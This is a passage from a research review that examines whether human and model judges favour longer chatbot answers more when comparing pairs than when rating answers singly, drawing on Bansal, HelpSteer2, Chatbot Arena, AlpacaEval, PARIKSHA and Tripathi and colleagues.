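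Random variation is a less convincing explanation for GPT-3.5-Turbo, because the researchers ran it at a temperature of zero, which makes a model's output nearly the same every time. But the two prompts differed in more than format. The researchers told the model to think step by step before giving a score, but to print only its choice when comparing answers. They recorded a tie when the verdict changed with the order of the answers, which could also account for many of the pairs that tied only in comparisons.

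Dsouza and Kovatchev removed one source of noise by having the same people use both formats. They recruited 33 people from a graduate computer science course and took 720 pairs of answers from a public dataset released by the AI company Anthropic. Each person rated 80 unpaired answers from 1 to 5 and compared the same answers in 40 pairs, with the option of no preference. Participants did the two tasks at different times and saw the items in a different order. Two people judged each pair. The researchers asked about "quality" and deliberately left the word undefined.

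The table gives the results for the full dataset. The last column gives half credit for one-sided ties, as in the calculation above.

| | Same verdict | Opposite winners | Agreement with half credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people, both rating | 54% | 14% | 70% |
| Two people, both comparing | 59% | 19% | 70% |
| One person, ratings against comparisons | 60% | 12% | 74% |

People who used both formats agreed with themselves slightly more than two people using the same format agreed with each other. They were also the least likely to pick opposite winners. So who judged an answer seems to matter at least as much as the format.

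Dsouza and Kovatchev nevertheless suggest that the formats may measure different things, partly because agreement between formats was weaker than agreement within them. But it was weaker only after they removed pairs on which the two people's scores were three or more points apart. Removing those pairs necessarily raises agreement between the two people, but it raises one person's agreement across formats much less. They also found that people mostly disagreed about different pairs in the two formats. With only two judgements per pair, though, chance alone would produce a lot of that difference.

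Their conclusion could still be right, depending on how often people would repeat their own verdicts. If people who compared the same pairs again a month later gave the same verdict 85% of the time, 60% agreement across formats would indicate a large format effect, but if they did so only 62% of the time, there would be hardly any effect. Neither study has this figure, so each can show at most that reversals are fairly uncommon, at 12% to 14% of pairs, and that noise could account for many of them.

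### Average length in each format

Bansal and colleagues also looked at whether their annotators favoured longer answers. They calculated the average length, in words, of the answers that received each rating.

| Rating | Rated by people | Rated by GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45.4 | 32.4 |
| 3 | 49.7 | 45.2 |
| 4 | 48.9 | 41.5 |
| 5 | 46.3 | 47.0 |
| 6 | 47.7 | 48.7 |
| 7 | 48.3 | 46.7 |

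The human ratings show no trend with answer length. In the human comparisons, preferred and unpreferred answers both averaged 49.5 words. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, preferred answers averaged 49.0 words and unpreferred answers 50.2. The researchers conclude that their data are not biased towards longer answers in either format, but add that people may prefer longer answers in general.

This is weak evidence about length, mainly because the answers were short. The researchers set a maximum length of 128, presumably in tokens (about 100 words), and the average was less than 50. The dataset therefore has few of the long, padded answers that raise concerns about verbosity. Answers that reached the limit also stopped mid-sentence, which some raters complained about. This defect in the longest answers could have cancelled out any preference for length.

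Averaging the ratings across all the prompts can also hide a preference for longer answers. A prompt that asks for a story will get longer answers than one that asks for a date, however people rate them. If Alpaca-7B was worse at stories than at dates, people could have favoured the longer answer to every prompt and the table would still show no trend.

The comparisons avoid that problem because each pair shares a prompt, but preferred and rejected answers can have the same average length even if longer answers win more often. For example, if the longer answer wins 60 of 100 pairs when it is 10 words longer, and loses the other 40 when it is 15 words longer, the preferred answers are 600 words longer in total in the first group and 600 words shorter in the second, so the averages are equal. That could easily happen if people like a little extra detail but dislike a lot of it.

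In the comparisons, the preferred answers were no longer on average than the rejected ones, so people comparing these short answers probably did not have a strong, consistent preference for the longer one. If the answers in a typical pair differed by 20 words and the longer one won 60% of the time regardless of the gap, the preferred answers would have been 4 words longer on average.

The difference between formats is harder to judge because the researchers measured length differently for each. The only hint of a trend is in GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings, where answers that scored 2 averaged 32 words. That would make ratings more favourable to length than comparisons, the opposite of what evaluability predicts. But a very short answer may have failed to do the task, and the worked examples in the model's prompts favoured fuller answers in both formats. In the comparison prompt, one answer was better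 partly because it gave "more useful details", and in the rating prompt, one deserved a low score partly because it had no explanations.

### Two longer answers that won the comparison

Bansal and colleagues asked workers to explain their judgements of 50 pairs. They print three of the pairs in which the rating and the comparison conflicted. In two of these, the longer answer won the comparison but got the lower rating.

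In the clearer case, the prompt requires a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words. The question must use the word "peeling" and mention two people, PersonX and PersonY, only once each. Neither answer contains a blank. The shorter one, at 31 words, is a question about which of the two is better at peeling oranges. The longer one is a 61-word story in which PersonY asks for a sip of orange juice and PersonX eventually gives in.

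Two of the three workers who compared the answers chose the longer one. One said it made more sense, and the other liked that it was a sort of riddle and found the shorter answer boring. The workers who rated the answers scored the shorter one higher. They gave it 4, 4 and 5, and gave the longer one 2, 1 and 2, so the rounded ratings were 4 and 2. Two of the three who rated the longer answer mentioned the word limit, but none of the workers who compared the answers did.

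This fits the research on joint and separate evaluation. Raters could judge length against the word limit, while people comparing the answers could judge each against the other and seem to have paid more attention to the differences between them than to the instructions. Length, or the livelier story that came with it, helped the longer answer in the comparison but hurt it in the ratings. However, the longer answer also broke the rules more badly, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of length from that of quality.

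The example also conflicts with the paper's abstract, according to which people rated denser answers higher but preferred accuracy when they compared answers. In the example, the people comparing preferred the answer the researchers call denser, while the raters insisted that answers follow the instructions. "Dense" seems to mean containing a lot of material, since the longer answer does not have more relevant content per word.

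In the other case, the prompt asks what the video game series *Age of Empires* is and includes a long passage about it. One answer summarises the passage in about 100 words, and the other copies about 145 words of it (more than the stated maximum should allow). Both stop mid-sentence. All three workers who compared them chose the copied text because it had more information. The raters gave the copy scores of 2, 6 and 4, and the summary 4, 6 and 5. Two of those who rated the copy objected that it copied the source or failed to summarise it.

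The studies of lecturers suggested a similar coverage effect, in which people notice what an answer leaves out when they have another to compare it with. But the average ratings differ by only one point, with three raters per answer, so the difference could be chance. Both answers in the third conflicting pair are 11 words long, so length cannot explain that reversal.

Two printed examples do not establish how often this happens, but the 500 human pairs in the researchers' released data could give a better estimate. With ties counted as half a win, a reversal shifts the longer answer's result by a whole win, and a tie in only one format shifts it by half a win. If every mismatch favoured the longer answer in the comparison, its raw win rate would be about 37 percentage points higher there than in the ratings (14.2 from reversals plus half of 45 from ties in only one format). If 60% of each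 kind of mismatch favoured it in the comparison and 40% in the ratings, the gap would be about 7 points.

With 500 pairs, the standard error of that gap is a little over 2 points, so a gap of 7 points would be detectable. The gap would still need adjusting for answer quality.

### Ratings made side by side

NVIDIA collected judgements on a much larger scale, to train reward models. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes the ratings, and *HelpSteer2-Preference* describes the comparisons. About 1,000 annotators in the United States worked on roughly 10,000 prompts with two answers each. For each prompt, an annotator rated one answer and then the other, from 0 to 4, on five attributes: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The annotator then said which answer was better, and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. Annotators could not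 choose a tie, but they could say that neither answer was valid.

The preferences correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings, which suggests that it hardly matters whether people rate or compare answers once they see both. The correlation was 0.55 in Dsouza and Kovatchev's data, where people rated answers in isolation.

Part of that gap comes from how NVIDIA's researchers collected and filtered the data. An annotator who has just given one answer a 4 and the other a 2 is unlikely to prefer the lower-rated one. The researchers also kept only the three most similar judgements for each pair, and discarded the pair if those three were still far apart. This raised annotators' agreement on preferences from 0.49 to 0.84, on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The filtering makes both sets of labels less noisy, so they correlate more strongly with each other.

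Another result from Bansal and colleagues suggests that seeing both answers matters. They collected side-by-side ratings of 500 pairs and converted them into preferences, 58% of which did not match the preferences from isolated ratings. Comparisons had mismatched the isolated ratings about as often. If rating answers instead of choosing between them made a big difference, the side-by-side ratings should have matched the isolated ones more often than the comparisons did. But the researchers do not report how well side-by-side ratings matched the comparisons, or how often two sets of isolated ratings would mismatch, so noise could again explain most of the 58%.

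NVIDIA's data also show how coarse a five-point scale is. The two answers had equal helpfulness ratings in about 27% of pairs, but annotators still consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of those, which is about 12% of all pairs, or more than 1,000. Wang and colleagues had predicted this, since two answers can both deserve a 3 while one is still preferable.

These pairs would be a good place to look for an effect of length, because the same people had already rated the two answers equally helpful. If the longer answer won much more than half of them, length would be a plausible reason. However, *HelpSteer2-Preference* does not break the results down by length, and the high overall correlation of 0.90 between ratings and preferences does not rule out such an effect. If the difference in length correlated at 0.08 with the difference in helpfulness ratings, its correlation with the preferences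 could be anything from about −0.36 to 0.50. The extremes are unlikely, because much of what the ratings fail to explain must be noise, but length could still affect the choice noticeably more than it affects the ratings.

### Instructions about length

Anyone who did that analysis would also have to consider what Wang and colleagues told annotators about length. The guidelines for choosing an answer listed four criteria in order of importance: following instructions, correctness, formatting and clarity. Under clarity, annotators had to penalise verbosity and irrelevant information. If two answers were otherwise tied, annotators had to prefer the shorter one. A low win rate for longer answers in the pairs with equal ratings might therefore mean only that annotators followed the guidelines.

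An annotator who learned mainly from the worked examples, rather than the rules, would probably have concluded that longer answers are better. The researchers illustrated "slightly better" with two correct answers about photosynthesis, and the one they presented as better is about twice as long as the other. In the model explanation, they praise its style and formatting and add that it "gives additional facts". In the example for "better", about renewable energy, the winning answer is a little longer, and they again mention additional information in the explanation. These examples do not contradict the rules, because additional information may be useful.

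The order of the criteria could have had the same effect. An incomplete answer counted as less correct than a complete one, so a longer answer could win on correctness by covering more before the annotator reached the rule about verbosity, which came last.

Annotators also had to explain their choices in writing. Wang and colleagues used a language model to label the topics in about 6,600 of these explanations. It labeled 77.5% as discussing helpfulness, 61.4% correctness, 30.3% coherence, 23.6% verbosity or succinctness, and 8.0% complexity. A simple search for words such as "concise" and "detailed" identified only 4.0% as discussing verbosity.

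So annotators mentioned length fairly often, but we can't tell from the counts whether they liked it, because "concise" and "comprehensive" belong to the same category. Words like "complete", "informative" and "missing" count towards correctness, yet an annotator could easily use them to explain why a longer answer was better. When the researchers asked the model about more specific qualities, it classified 63.7% of the explanations as discussing how informative the answers were and 19.7% as discussing how concise or focused they were. An annotator who preferred an answer for its length might also give another reason without realising it. There are no written explanations for the ratings, so we can't check whether annotators thought about length more when they had to choose between answers.

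### Length and helpfulness ratings

For the ratings, Wang, Dong and colleagues do report a correlation of 0.08 between helpfulness and the number of characters in an answer, and of 0.06 between helpfulness and the answer's verbosity rating. A correlation of 0.08 means that length accounts for less than 1% of the variation in helpfulness. In HelpSteer, an earlier NVIDIA dataset, the two correlations were 0.20 and 0.26. The researchers take the drop as a sign that verbosity influenced annotators less in the newer dataset.

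One of the changes from HelpSteer was that annotators rated the two answers to a prompt one after the other. If seeing two answers together made people value length more, the correlation should have risen instead of falling.

But too much else changed for this to count as evidence against the evaluability hypothesis. The newer answers came from stronger models and averaged 1,493 characters instead of 497. A shorter answer may well leave out something important when answers are around 80 words long, but it may leave out only padding when they are around 250. The prompts were also different, each answer had at least three annotators instead of one, and the researchers discarded about half of the annotations.

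Like Bansal and colleagues' averages, the correlations pool answers to different prompts, so they do not measure whether people rated the longer of two answers to the same prompt higher. A correlation could also be weak because helpfulness rises with length up to a point and then falls. The ratings show little sign of a strong overall preference for length, but *HelpSteer2-Preference* does not report the matching correlation for pairwise comparisons, so the two formats cannot be compared this way.

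### Whole conversations

*Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022), a study of earlier chatbots, comes closer to linking format with length. It tested how well different methods could tell two chatbots apart. In one method, a paid worker chatted with one chatbot, each sending six messages, and then rated it from 1 to 5. In another, a worker read two finished conversations with different chatbots and picked the chatbot they would prefer to talk to for a long time. In a third, a worker chose between two possible replies at every turn of a live conversation.

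Comparing whole conversations tended to work best when the chatbots differed in ways that only emerged over several turns, such as the average length of their replies. Ratings did less well in those cases but worked well when the chatbots were similar and one was slightly better, such as two versions with different numbers of parameters.

The evaluability hypothesis would predict this if the usual length of a chatbot's replies is hard to judge without comparing it with another chatbot's. However, comparisons can detect a difference in length without favouring longer replies, since they would detect it equally well if people consistently chose the chatbot that wrote less. The workers who rated a chatbot had talked to it themselves, while those who compared two conversations had only read them. People may feel differently about long messages when they have to answer them.

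The result may also not apply to single answers. Choosing between two replies at each turn is more like an ordinary pairwise comparison, but Smith and colleagues recommend that method for a different purpose, detecting which chatbot's replies better suit the conversation so far. A ten-word difference in length may not stand out in one pair of replies, but it is easier to notice when repeated over six.

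## Length in large collections of ratings and of comparisons

Several projects have collected tens of thousands of judgements or more and measured how strongly length is associated with approval. The association is about the same size in comparisons and ratings when both are converted to a common unit, although it appears as a moderate advantage for the longer answer in comparisons and a weak correlation with length in ratings. The collections also differ in their prompts, answers, judges and guidelines, and any of these differences could produce a gap between the formats or hide one.

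### Votes on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena) ranks chatbots by fitting a logistic regression to its users' votes. Each chatbot has a strength, and the difference between two strengths predicts how often one beats the other. In August 2024 the site's operators added terms for the style of the answers. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the length term for answers A and B is a normalised version of

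(length A − length B) / (length A + length B),

with length in tokens. Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative. Before normalisation, a 40-token answer scores 0.33 against a 20-token one, while a 520-token answer scores only 0.02 against a 500-token one.

The coefficient for length was 0.267 when length was the only style term and 0.249 when terms for headers, lists and bold text were added. None of those three had a coefficient above 0.031. LMSYS does not define the normalisation, but it usually means dividing by the standard deviation. In that case, an answer that is one standard deviation longer than its opponent wins about 56% of votes if the two chatbots are equally strong. LMSYS does not report the standard deviation, so we can't tell how much longer that answer is. If the standard deviation were 0.3, for example, the answer would be nearly twice as long as the other.

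Answer quality probably accounts for some of this advantage. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, presumably because answers with lists tend to be long and the list term absorbed part of the effect of length. The regression has no term for the quality of each answer, so the length term may absorb part of the effect of quality in the same way. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where working through the steps makes an answer both longer and more likely to be right. Its staff hoped to run randomised trials of length, which would avoid this problem.

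Even a modest coefficient can change the rankings a lot, because many chatbots are close in strength. Adjusting for length alone moved Grok-2-mini from 6th place to 15th.

In April 2025, Chen, Chiang and colleagues refitted the model with extra terms for emoji and tone (*Does Sentiment Matter Too?*). The length coefficient was 0.238, more than five times as large as any other. That is close to the 2024 value, but the two regressions used different votes and terms, and neither post includes standard errors.

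The operators have since changed which votes they count and how they weight them. According to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025), in July 2025 they tightened their filter for repeated prompts, which discards about 10% of votes, and revised the weighting that makes frequent pairings count for less. In May 2026 they began counting votes from ordinary chats that the site converts into comparisons. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) notes that these chats tend to have longer and harder prompts, and that the operators use only votes that pick a winner.

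How ties are counted could change the coefficient by itself. Suppose the longer answer wins 45% of votes, loses 35% and ties 20%. If ties count as halves, its win rate is 55%, or 0.20 in log-odds. If the operators leave ties out, its win rate is 56%, or 0.25. This difference is larger than the one between the 2024 and 2025 coefficients, even though users' preferences are the same. The value of 0.238 may therefore not describe the votes Arena collects now.

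Other rankings make the same kind of adjustment. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a ranking based on users' side-by-side comparisons that controls for answer length, formatting and loading time.

### How AlpacaEval removes length

The creators of AlpacaEval, which relies on GPT-4's comparisons of each chatbot with a baseline, did not control for length at first, because people had shown similar biases on the data they analysed. Once developers began competing on the leaderboard, they could exploit GPT-4's preference for length in ways that would probably not have worked on people. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues therefore fitted this model to GPT-4's verdicts:

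logit P(chatbot wins) = (θ − θ₀) + φ × tanh(length difference / s) + (ψ − ψ₀) × γ.

The chatbot's strength is θ, and φ is the effect of length on GPT-4's verdicts about that chatbot. γ measures how hard the instruction is for the baseline, and ψ allows for chatbots that do relatively well or badly on hard instructions. The subscript 0 marks the baseline's values. The length difference is the length of the chatbot's answer minus the length of the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of these differences. The tanh function makes the effect level off. It is 0.76 for an answer one standard deviation longer than the baseline's and 0.96 for an answer two standard deviations longer, so the second standard deviation adds only about a quarter as much as the first.

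The fitting has three steps:

1. Estimate γ for all 805 instructions from a joint regression on more than 120 chatbots, with the multiplier ψ − ψ₀ fixed at 1.
2. Keep those values and fit θ, φ and ψ separately for each chatbot, so that adding a new chatbot does not change anyone else's score.
3. Set the length term to zero, recompute the probability of a win on each instruction, and average.

Suppose a chatbot has φ = 1, a strength 0.8 below the baseline's, and answers that are always one standard deviation shorter. On an instruction with γ = 0, its predicted win rate is the logistic function of −0.8 − 0.76, or 17%. Setting the length term to zero raises this to 31%. The adjustment had about the same effect on the June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were a little over half as long as the baseline's. Its win rate rose from 15.8% to 30.2%, and it moved up 20 places.

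A developer could try to cheat by cutting short the answers on which a chatbot does badly. All its bad answers would then be short, so the regression would attribute the losses to their length, and the adjustment would cancel those losses. Dubois and colleagues prevent this with a mild penalty on large values of φ, which pushes the regression to attribute poor results first to the chatbot's strength and only then to length.

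The adjustment works unevenly. It nearly removed the effect of telling Mixtral-8x7B to be concise or verbose, with win rates staying between 23.0% and 23.7%. But the June 2023 GPT-4 still scored 21.6% when told to be concise and 33.8% when told to be verbose. The adjustment reduced GPT-4's range from 13.8 points to 12.2, though the range shrank more in log-odds, by about 40%. Verbose answers may have contained more useful detail, or the regression may have missed some of GPT-4's preference for length. The published win rates aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

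GPT-4 probably rewarded length more than Chatbot Arena's users did. The adjustment brought AlpacaEval's ranking closer to Arena's, which at the time had no length adjustment. If GPT-4 and Arena's users had rewarded length equally, removing its effect from only AlpacaEval's ranking should have pushed the two rankings apart. However, the improvement in the correlation could be chance (p = 0.07).

### The longer answer in ten Indian languages

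In *PARIKSHA*, Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024) had people and a model compare the same answers. They wrote 20 prompts in each of ten Indian languages, on health, finance and local culture, and collected answers from 30 chatbots. Within each language they paired every chatbot with every other on every prompt, for a total of 21,690 comparisons including some repeats. Three native speakers judged each pair on a smartphone, with the option of a tie, and the majority decided. GPT-4-32K, an OpenAI model, also judged every pair.

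People and GPT-4 both slightly preferred the longer answer, people a little more than GPT-4. The preference grew with the difference in length, and for GPT-4 it levelled off at a longer-win rate of about 0.6 when the difference was 40 to 100 words. Beyond 100 words, the preference shrank.

Watts and colleagues suspect that very long answers often contained gibberish, because many of the chatbots were poor at these languages. They also asked the chatbots to stay under 300 words and cut off answers where necessary, so a pair whose lengths differ by more than 100 words is more likely to include a truncated answer. A third possible explanation for the drop, and the only one about how people judge length, is that people like some extra detail but not a lot.

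A rate of 0.5 is neutral in this analysis, so the researchers must have either excluded ties or counted them as halves, but they do not say which. People called more ties than GPT-4 did. If ties counted as halves, those extra ties pulled the rate for people towards 0.5, and the published rate understates their preference in the pairs where they chose a winner.

People favoured longer answers more than GPT-4 did in *PARIKSHA*, but the opposite was true in AlpacaEval's data, where the longer-win rate was 0.64 for people and 0.68 for GPT-4. One likely reason is that *PARIKSHA*'s prompt for GPT-4 included an instruction not to let length influence its evaluation, while the guidelines for people had nothing about length. Both projects used pairwise comparisons, so which judge favours length more can differ between collections with the same format.

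### Length and scores

The correlation between length and helpfulness was 0.20 in NVIDIA's HelpSteer ratings and 0.08 in its HelpSteer2 ratings. A more recent study includes scores from people and from 2026 models, but it measures something different.

Peng, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPREPOQA*, built a system that answers programmers' questions about large codebases. To check their model judges, they had three human experts and three models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) score six systems' answers to a sample of 60 questions. Scores ran from 0 to 20 and covered correctness, completeness, relevance, clarity and reasoning. The researchers then correlated the difference between the experts' and the models' average scores with the length of the answer.

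The correlation was 0.179. Compared with people, models therefore scored long answers slightly higher relative to short ones, and length accounted for about 3% of the variation in the gap between their scores. The correlation does not measure how much either group rewarded length, because it would have been zero if models and people had both given long answers ten extra points.

| Length of answer | Share of answers | Models' score minus experts', out of 100 |
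|---|---|---|
| Under 100 words | 53.9% | −4.85 |
| 100 to 300 words | 14.6% | −1.16 |
| Over 300 words | 31.4% | −3.06 |

Models were stricter than people at every length, but the difference was smallest for answers of medium length. If the models had steadily preferred longer answers, the difference would have been smallest for the longest ones.

The short answers may also have been worse. All six systems in this sample used GPT-5.1. In the main results, GPT-5.1 asked directly, with no access to the code, used 87 output tokens per question and scored an average of 52 out of 100. Peng and colleagues' own system used thousands of tokens, including those spent searching, and scored 70. If models give wrong answers lower scores than experts do, they would also give short answers lower scores than experts do, even if length itself had no effect. Peng and colleagues describe a regression of scores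 on length that adjusts for the system, which would have helped separate these explanations, but they do not publish its length coefficient.

The reported p value of 0.006 is also odd. A correlation of 0.179 across 360 answers would have a p value below 0.001, while 0.006 fits about 235 answers. Either the analysis left some answers out or one of the numbers is wrong.

The researchers also report that people and models agreed on 88.2% of "pairwise preferences", but these are differences between scores. Nobody compared two answers directly, so the preferences provide no evidence about comparisons.

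### Different collections in one unit

The Chatbot Arena coefficient for length is in log-odds, so it has to be converted before it can be compared with NVIDIA's correlations. If the Arena normalisation is the usual one, the coefficient of 0.249 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.12 between the relative difference in length and the vote, which falls between the correlations for NVIDIA's two rating datasets. The conversion is crude because the Arena regression adjusts for the strength of each chatbot and NVIDIA's correlations do not. Still, the figures give no obvious reason to think that the preference for longer answers is stronger in comparisons than in ratings.

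Even a clear gap between a collection of comparisons and a collection of ratings would be weak evidence of a format effect, partly because of how the pairs are chosen. Developers often collect comparisons of answers that are close in quality, because they learn little from a pair with an obvious winner. Suppose being longer always adds 0.4 to an answer's log-odds of winning. When two answers are equally good, the longer one wins 60% of the time. If instead one answer is better by 2 in log-odds, and the better answer is the longer one in half of the pairs, the longer answer wins 92% of the time when it is better and 17% when it is worse, or 54% overall. The judge is equally sensitive to length in both cases, but the longer answer's win rate is six percentage points higher for the close pairs.

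The correlation between length and rating similarly depends on the pool of answers. Suppose an answer one standard deviation longer gets 0.2 extra points because of its length, and everything else that affects ratings has a standard deviation of 1 point. The correlation is then about 0.20. If the researchers add some terrible answers and some superb ones, so that the standard deviation from everything else doubles to 2 points, the correlation falls to about 0.10. Including weak chatbots in a collection can therefore make length look less important if length and quality are unrelated, but it can make length look more important if the weak chatbots also write short answers.

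The judging conditions differ too. Arena's users vote on answers to their own prompts, so they know how much detail they wanted, while NVIDIA's annotators judged answers to other people's prompts. *PARIKSHA*'s annotators read on a phone, where two 300-word answers require a lot of scrolling, and had to explain each choice aloud. Any of these conditions could change how people react to a long answer.

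### Both formats in one collection

Judging the same answers in both formats, as *PARIKSHA* did, removes the differences in prompts and answers. People and GPT-4 scored each of its 2,880 answers individually, giving up to 2 points for language, up to 2 for how well the answer did the task, and 1 if it contained no false statements. Watts and colleagues report no analysis of length for these scores, but an analyst could convert the total scores into preferences and plot how often the longer answer wins against the difference in length. This curve could be shown next to the one for comparisons, counting ties as half a win in both.

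Another advantage of this dataset over the studies in the previous section is that the researchers repeated about 10% of the pairs with the two answers swapped. Both people and GPT-4 gave the same verdict more than 90% of the time. An analyst could therefore check whether ratings and comparisons disagree more often than repeated comparisons do, though there is no similar measure of consistency for the scores.

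The data are less informative than the count of about 19,700 distinct pairs suggests, because each answer appears in 11 to 19 pairs. One unusually good long answer can win all of its pairs, so the margin of error should come from resampling the 200 prompts instead of treating the pairs as independent.

Different criteria are a bigger obstacle. In the ratings, an answer loses a point if it contains even one false statement, and longer answers have more chances to include one. If each sentence has a 5% chance of being false, a 5-sentence answer is free of errors 77% of the time and a 15-sentence answer only 46% of the time. Scores would therefore fall with length even if the extra sentences were as reliable as the rest. People comparing two answers had no such rule and may have forgiven a single mistake in a fuller answer.

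GPT-4's instructions differed further. Both prompts told it to ignore length, but the prompt for comparisons also asked it to consider "depth" and the level of detail. The prompt for scores told it to mark down "overly verbose or stilted phrasing" and gave unrequested detail as a reason to withhold full marks for the task. A larger preference for length in GPT-4's comparisons would be unsurprising, since the wording could account for it. GPT-4 also tended to give higher scores than people did, so more of its scores would reach the top of the scale and tie.

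The human scores would therefore be the better place to start. Limiting the analysis to pairs in which people found no false statements in either answer would keep longer answers from being penalised for having more chances to be wrong. Most annotators said comparisons were easier and quicker than scoring because they did not have to evaluate every aspect of an answer in detail. That counts against the idea that comparing answers overloads people, at least with answers this short. But a quicker, less thorough judgement could still depend more on length. If it did, people's comparisons should favour the longer of two error-free answers more than their scores do.

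## Model judges given answers rewritten to be wordier

Researchers can have a language model rewrite an answer at greater length, then ask a model judge to assess both versions by rating and by pairwise comparison. This experiment would be slower and more expensive with human judges. Tripathi and colleagues came close to it in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*. They found that rewriting the losing answer made it win almost four times as often in comparisons as in ratings, and they recommend ratings for tasks such as instruction-following. The paper provides fairly good evidence that the formats differ, but only weak evidence that length has anything to do with the difference.

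### Flip rates for rewritten answers

The main experiment uses six chatbots' answers to MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions that Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. Tripathi and colleagues used four open models as judges, small and large versions of Llama and Qwen. Each judge compared pairs of answers and also scored the answers separately from 1 to 7. The researchers then had o3-mini, an OpenAI model, rewrite the losing answer and had the judge evaluate the answers again. They counted a flip if the rewritten answer now won.

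They repeated this with rewrites in three styles: assertive, prolix (wordy) and sycophantic (flattering or overly agreeable). The table gives the share of pairs that flipped.

| Judge | Comparisons: assertive / prolix / sycophantic | Ratings: assertive / prolix / sycophantic |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 33.3% / 31.0% / 34.0% | 9.5% / 8.0% / 10.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42.5% / 39.0% / 32.0% | 7.0% / 12.0% / 7.5% |
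| Qwen2.5 3B | 41.0% / 35.5% / 37.5% | 11.0% / 9.0% / 10.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 25.5% / 35.2% / 36.0% | 8.5% / 8.0% / 10.2% |
| Average | 35.5% / 35.2% / 34.9% | 9.0% / 9.25% / 9.7% |

Wordier rewrites flipped an average of 35.2% of comparisons and 9.25% of ratings, and the gap between the two was large for every judge. A flip isn't necessarily a mistake, since the judge's original verdict could have been wrong. The researchers state that they measured change here rather than accuracy.

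### How much longer the answers became

"Prolix" suggests extra words, but the instructions to o3-mini did not ask for any. They asked for dense, technical language with advanced vocabulary and intricate syntax, as if one expert were writing for another. They also told the model not to change any facts or correct any errors. Tripathi and colleagues do not report how much longer the rewrites were, but they print three examples in all the styles. These are the word counts, leaving out the user's messages:

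| Example | Original | Assertive | Prolix | Sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arctic weather | 74 | 76 | 98 | 115 |
| Passengers on a bus | 21 | 22 | 45 | 82 |
| Overtaking in a race | 28 | 51 | 78 | 81 |

The prolix versions are 1.3, 2.1 and 2.8 times as long as the originals. The sycophantic versions are even longer, because they praise the user and add closing pleasantries, while two of the three assertive versions are barely longer than the originals. In both formats, the average flip rates are almost identical across the types of rewrite. If length caused the flips, the assertive rewrites should have caused the fewest and the sycophantic ones the most.

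Three examples is a small sample, and the Arctic one comes from a different dataset. But the other rewrites probably follow the same pattern, because adding flattery takes extra words while adding confidence mostly doesn't.

The similar rates suggest that the flips have a common cause. It could be the rewriting itself, since o3-mini writes much better than some of the chatbots it edited, such as LLaMA-13B, and may have improved their prose whatever style it was using. Many of the original verdicts may also have been so close that almost any edit could have changed them. A neutral paraphrase of about the same length as the original answer would have tested both explanations. Subtracting the flip rate for neutral paraphrases from the rate for prolix rewrites, separately for each format, would have come much closer to measuring length sensitivity.

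The results for Qwen2.5 72B suggest that length may have an effect. The two wordier styles flipped its comparisons about 10 percentage points more often than the assertive style did, but prolix rewrites flipped its ratings no more often than assertive ones. For Llama 3.3 70B, prolix rewrites flipped slightly fewer comparisons than assertive ones, but more ratings.

### How ties enter the flip rate

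Ratings could also have a lower flip rate because they are too coarse to show small changes, as in the rounding model described earlier. Suppose the winning answer is at 5.8 on the judge's hidden scale and the losing one is at 5.4, so they get a 6 and a 5. A rewrite then adds 0.6 to the losing answer's hidden score. The comparison flips, but the ratings are now tied at 6, which does not count as a flip. To flip the ratings, the rewrite would have to add more than 1.1 points.

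Whether this happened depends on whether the researchers rounded the scores, which they do not specify for MT-Bench. They say they used probability-weighted scores, as Jeong and colleagues did, and such scores should almost never tie. Yet on another dataset they report "identical scores" for 85% to 93% of pairs, so they must have rounded the scores there or used only the most likely one. If they did neither on MT-Bench, coarseness cannot explain the gap in flip rates.

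They also do not say how they counted pairs that tied at the start and so had no losing answer to rewrite. If they counted those pairs as unflipped, the ratings would look more stable than they were. To explain the whole gap, ties would have to make up 74% of the rated pairs, because 9.25% of all pairs would then be about 35% of the pairs with a winner. That seems unlikely, because when GPT-4 judged MT-Bench for Zheng and colleagues, its ratings and its comparisons both picked a winner about 60% of the time, so its ratings tied in at most about 40% of pairs. If 40% of pairs tied here, the corrected flip rate for ratings would be about 15%. The Llama and Qwen judges may have tied more often, though, because they used a 7-point scale and GPT-4 used a 10-point one.

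Zheng and colleagues also had GPT-4 judge unedited answers in both formats. When it picked a winner in both, it picked the same one in 95% to 97% of cases. Among those pairs, how often the longer answer won could therefore differ between formats by at most 5 percentage points. But the six chatbots varied widely in quality, so many verdicts were probably easy, and a preference for length has more influence when the answers are close in quality.

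### Robust or merely coarse

In Tripathi and colleagues' other experiment, the only criterion was whether an answer obeyed formatting instructions. The dataset has 400 prompts, each with a question and three such instructions. For both ratings and pairwise comparisons, the judges were also told not to let length influence them, so different instructions about length cannot explain the results.

When both answers followed all three instructions and differed only in style, the correct verdict was a tie, which the judges could declare in either format. The ratings tied in 84.6% to 93.2% of these pairs, depending on the judge, and the comparisons tied in 2.4% to 7.3%. The researchers take this as evidence that comparisons exaggerate small differences.

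Part of the contrast may come from how the researchers combined verdicts. They showed each pair in both orders and recorded the probabilities of "A", "B" and "tie". If they averaged these, a judge that favoured the wordier answer with a probability of 60% in one order and 45% in the other would count as preferring it, at 52.5%. Under Bansal and colleagues' rule, the same pair would be a tie because the verdict changed with the order. For the ratings, two answers that followed every instruction both deserved a 7, the highest score, so the judge could not rate the wordier one higher.

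A low tie rate is also not a bias in itself, because a judge that picked at random whenever it was unsure would rarely tie. Detecting bias requires looking at which answers win. Tripathi and colleagues report that the small judges often favoured wordy answers, while assertiveness influenced the large ones most.

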